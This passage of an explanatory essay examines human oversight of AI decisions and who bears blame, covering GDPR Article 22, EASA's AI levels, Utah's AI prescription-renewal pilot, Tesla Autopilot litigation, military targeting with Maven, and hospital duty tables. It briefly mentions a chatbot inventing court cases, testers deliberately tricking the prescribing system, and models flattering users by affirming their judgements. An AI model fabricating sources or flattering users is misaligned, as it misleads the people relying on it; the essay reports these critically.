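The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a gap. The article applies if software refuses a loan by itself, but if an employee clicks "confirm" on every refusal, the lender may argue that it doesn't. Wilson and colleagues worry that most AI systems will fall outside the rule because a person is involved somewhere, and that nobody will know how much that person does. They add that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have given companies a similar reason to describe their systems as having a human in the loop.

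The UK's data protection regulator says human input must be meaningful, so a token click shouldn't count as human involvement. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An applicant may still struggle to prove what a lender's employee did.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, included a proposal to weaken Article 22. A draft compromise among member states dropped the proposal, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the digital rights network EDRi.

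### Levels of AI in aviation

Aviation has a more precise way of assigning authority. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes four levels by the relationship between the AI and its user, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Supplies information that doesn't involve a decision | Decides and acts as before | Showing the weather at the destination |
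| 1 | Enhances the person's abilities | Decides, with the AI's help | Suggesting airports for an emergency landing |
| 2 | Makes some decisions automatically as part of a team | Oversees those decisions | Adjusting the route around a storm while the crew watches |
| 3 | Works with advanced automation | May be somewhere else, or not present at all | Flying a cargo drone |

EASA published guidance for Levels 1 and 2, and has since extended its draft guidance to Level 3. Settling the level in advance should let the crew know which decisions are theirs before anything goes wrong. Many offices leave this vague. A claims adviser's software might officially only make suggestions, while the daily target leaves the adviser time only to accept them.

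A level can't ensure that the crew has the time or skill to use its authority. Bainbridge raised the same objection to leaving emergencies to operators. EASA acknowledges that having a human in the loop isn't enough, and it has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. The 2026 amendment requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

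### Removing doctors in stages in Utah

In Utah, an AI agent made by Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression, and the state has approved a plan to gradually remove doctors from the process. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

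The AI can't issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number of permitted drugs at 192. Combining the accounts by Healthesystems and Fortune (2026), the plan is:

| Stage | What a clinician checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every renewal | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every decision | Afterwards |
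| Later patients | A random 10% | Afterwards |

The doctor starts as a reviewer who can stop a mistake, then becomes an auditor who can only find it later. This order is sensible because Utah can collect evidence while doctors still protect every patient, but 250 patients provide very little evidence. If doctors find no serious errors in 250 independent cases, the true rate could plausibly still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 cases without one, it could still be as high as 0.24%, or about one in 400.

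Accounts also differ on what the 250 refers to. Healthesystems describes 250 patients in total, and Fortune describes 250 renewals for each category of medication. The difference matters because 250 patients spread evenly over 192 drugs would be fewer than two per drug, so a dangerous mistake with one uncommon drug could easily go unnoticed until doctors had stopped approving renewals.

The final stage would be slow to reveal rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 is wrong, 10,000 renewals will contain about ten errors, and a 10% sample will include about one of them. By then, the other nine patients may have taken the medicine too.

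Doctronic says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. At that rate, the system and the clinicians would disagree in about two of every 250 cases, and the figure doesn't show who was right.

About three months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in an update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

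In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the state's medical board wanted the pilot stopped. By October, Utah was expanding its programme of AI pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August, and reports that two large health systems had signed on.

Responsibility should move from the doctor to the company as the doctor's role shrinks. In the first stage, according to Drug Topics (2026), the prescription carries the name of Doctronic's physician, who can refuse it. Later the company has most of the relevant knowledge and power, so it should answer for the AI's decisions. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Pharmacists can still refer a renewal to one of Doctronic's doctors, but they may become the last professionals to see it. It would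 be unfair to blame a pharmacist for an error that only the patient's full medical history could have revealed.

A better plan would make each stage depend on results as well as on the number of patients. Utah could set a maximum error rate for each class of drug, require enough cases to test it, and bring back advance approval if the rate rises or Doctronic changes the model.

### The moral crumple zone

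The pharmacist risks becoming what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails. This protects the technology and its makers at the expense of someone who had little control over what it did.

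The radiologist with one minute per scan fits this description. A useful test is to imagine a competent person with the same information, workload and authority. If that person would probably have failed too, blaming the reviewer won't prevent the next error.

A reviewer can also deserve the blame. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers relied on court decisions that an AI chatbot had invented. LexBlog describes the human reviewer as the safeguard that failed. This seems fair, because looking up a case is quick and part of a lawyer's job. A competent lawyer would have found that the cases didn't exist.

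*Benavides v. Tesla* is a harder test. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with the Autopilot driver-assistance system in Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour while reaching down for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked vehicle and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

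In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, leaving most of the fault with the driver. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists damages against Tesla of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

McGee doesn't fit Elish's idea very well. He could have watched the road, and Tesla maintained that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. A competent driver would probably have avoided the crash. But the jury didn't put all the blame on him. Unlike an individual driver, a company that designs a driver-assistance system can foresee that drivers will stop paying attention, and it can change the warnings, the monitoring of the driver or the roads on which the system works. Dividing the fault is consistent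 with the principle that duty should follow knowledge and power, though the 33% figure can't be derived from it.

Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Several groups supported the company in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The punitive damages would then be about $128 million. The Chamber's page on the case lists the appeal as pending.

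In the brief announced in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and stresses that the jury held the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. The jury's finding is weaker support than it seems, because Tesla's conduct could be bad enough to punish even if McGee was mostly to blame for the crash. The appeal may settle whether it was that bad, and the separate question of whether $200 million is too much.

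### A thousand targets in a day

Finding out who controlled a decision is hardest when the decision is military and secret. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the US military used Maven, an AI targeting system built by Palantir. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

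The cause of the Minab strike is in dispute. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision but didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

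"A human makes the final decision" could be true in very different situations. An analyst might study recent images of each building for signs of civilians. An officer might read a one-paragraph summary and approve the target. A commander might approve a list of 200 targets at once. Only the analyst does much to check whether the target is right.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. One officer approving them all would have no time to investigate any of them. With 50 officers on duty at all times, each could spend 72 minutes on a target, and staff may have prepared many of the targets before the war. The rate is therefore a good reason to ask how officers reviewed the targets, but it doesn't by itself show that they rushed.

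More time might not have helped either. If a file wrongly lists a building as military, an officer with only that file can't discover the mistake even in an hour, but someone with a recent photograph might find it in two minutes. If outdated intelligence did cause the Minab strike, much of the responsibility lies with whoever had to keep the target records current and whoever allowed strikes based on old ones. If commanders ignored warnings, they knew of the problem and could have stopped the strike.

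Amodei's uncertainty also shows how little a developer may know once a customer uses its model in secret. Anthropic can answer for what it knew about Claude's weaknesses and for the uses it agreed to, but it can't check a target it never sees. An investigation would need a record of what the AI proposed, what each person saw, how long they had and whether they could hold the strike, because without that record, calling the strike a "human decision" mainly identifies someone to blame.

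### Whether oversight rules make things worse

In a 2022 paper quoted by Wilson and colleagues, Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm, and that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. An agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm can add a reviewer, treat the flaw as dealt with and then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. The rule has then legitimised a system the agency should have rejected, and created a moral crumple zone in advance.

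Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan and approve or reject it.

Much of this is persuasive. The experiments with radiologists and heart sounds give good reason to doubt that a reviewer will correct a flawed system. It is harder to show that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. An agency under pressure to save money might have bought the same algorithm and run it without human oversight.

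Human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act is aimed in particular at risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider can't lawfully use a human reviewer as a substitute for an accurate system. But this has little effect unless a regulator enforces those other requirements.

There are good reasons to keep oversight rules. Someone wrongly refused a benefit needs a person who can hear an explanation that doesn't fit the form and reverse the decision. A rule also gives investigators specific things to look for, such as whether the reviewer had the authority to say no. LexBlog, which defends human review in law and similar professions, argues that such review is only a slogan unless reviewers have the time, information, incentive and authority to do it properly.

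These conditions are close to what Green would ask an agency to prove. A law could keep requiring oversight and also require the organisation to test it, for example by planting known errors before launch and at regular intervals afterwards. If reviewers caught only one in five of those errors, the organisation would have to improve the review or stop using the system, and it couldn't claim that the reviewers made the system safe.

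In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Isabella Banks (2026) argues that the debate focuses too much on one person and one machine. Banks holds that professional expertise comes partly from dealings with other people, so good oversight depends on reviewers having colleagues to consult and contact with both the system's developers and the people their decisions affect.

She worries that a confident AI answer gives people less reason to ask colleagues. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so. The study shows that the models can be poor critics, but not that doctors or judges who use AI talk to each other less. Researchers would have to measure that in the workplace.

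Contact with developers lets radiologists and developers combine what each knows about a tool's failures. A radiologist may notice that the tool fails on patients with metal implants but not know why. The developer may know that the training data contained few such patients, but not that the hospital treats so many. Patients can also supply facts missing from the record, and they may notice harm that the hospital would otherwise never hear about.

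Relationships don't determine who must act, though. If five colleagues discuss a doubtful scan, each may assume that another will report it. Banks's proposal is most useful alongside a list of who is responsible for each duty.

### A sample division of duties for brain scans

A hospital could divide the work in the brain-scan example as follows. The duties would need to fit local law and the hospital's staffing.

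| Duty | Who holds it | Evidence that they did it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose which bleeds the tool tends to miss, and warn every hospital when a new weakness appears | Developer | Error rates by size of bleed and type of scanner, on the first page of the instructions |
| Choose how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer bleeds | Head of radiology, after consulting emergency doctors and patients | A written decision with reasons |
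| Test the tool on the hospital's own scans before launch and after each update | Medical director | Results on scans with confirmed diagnoses |
| Set a caseload that leaves enough time for review | Radiology manager | Review times, and the share of planted errors that radiologists catch |
| Examine each scan and record any disagreement with the tool | Radiologist | The signed report and the tool's original output |
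| Switch the tool off if it seems to be failing | Any radiologist on duty | The time and reason in the log |
| Look for drift and decide when the tool can restart | Safety officer | Monthly comparison with confirmed diagnoses |
| Tell an injured patient what happened and arrange compensation | Hospital, which can then claim from the developer if the tool was defective | The letter to the patient and the incident report |
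| Compare incidents across hospitals and order a correction or withdrawal | Regulator | Published warnings and decisions |

The hospital should name a person and a deputy for each of its own duties, so that someone can still stop a faulty tool if a post falls vacant. It should also give them what they need to carry out the duty. For example, a safety officer can't detect drift without receiving confirmed diagnoses. If a manager can't reduce the caseload because there is no budget for another radiologist, that duty passes up to whoever controls the budget.

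With this division, the hospital can investigate the missed bleed from the opening example without starting with the radiologist who signed the report. The developer answers for burying the warning, the medical director for skipping the local test, and the manager for allowing only one minute. If all three had done their jobs and the radiologist had signed the report without opening the scan, the radiologist would answer for the missed bleed.
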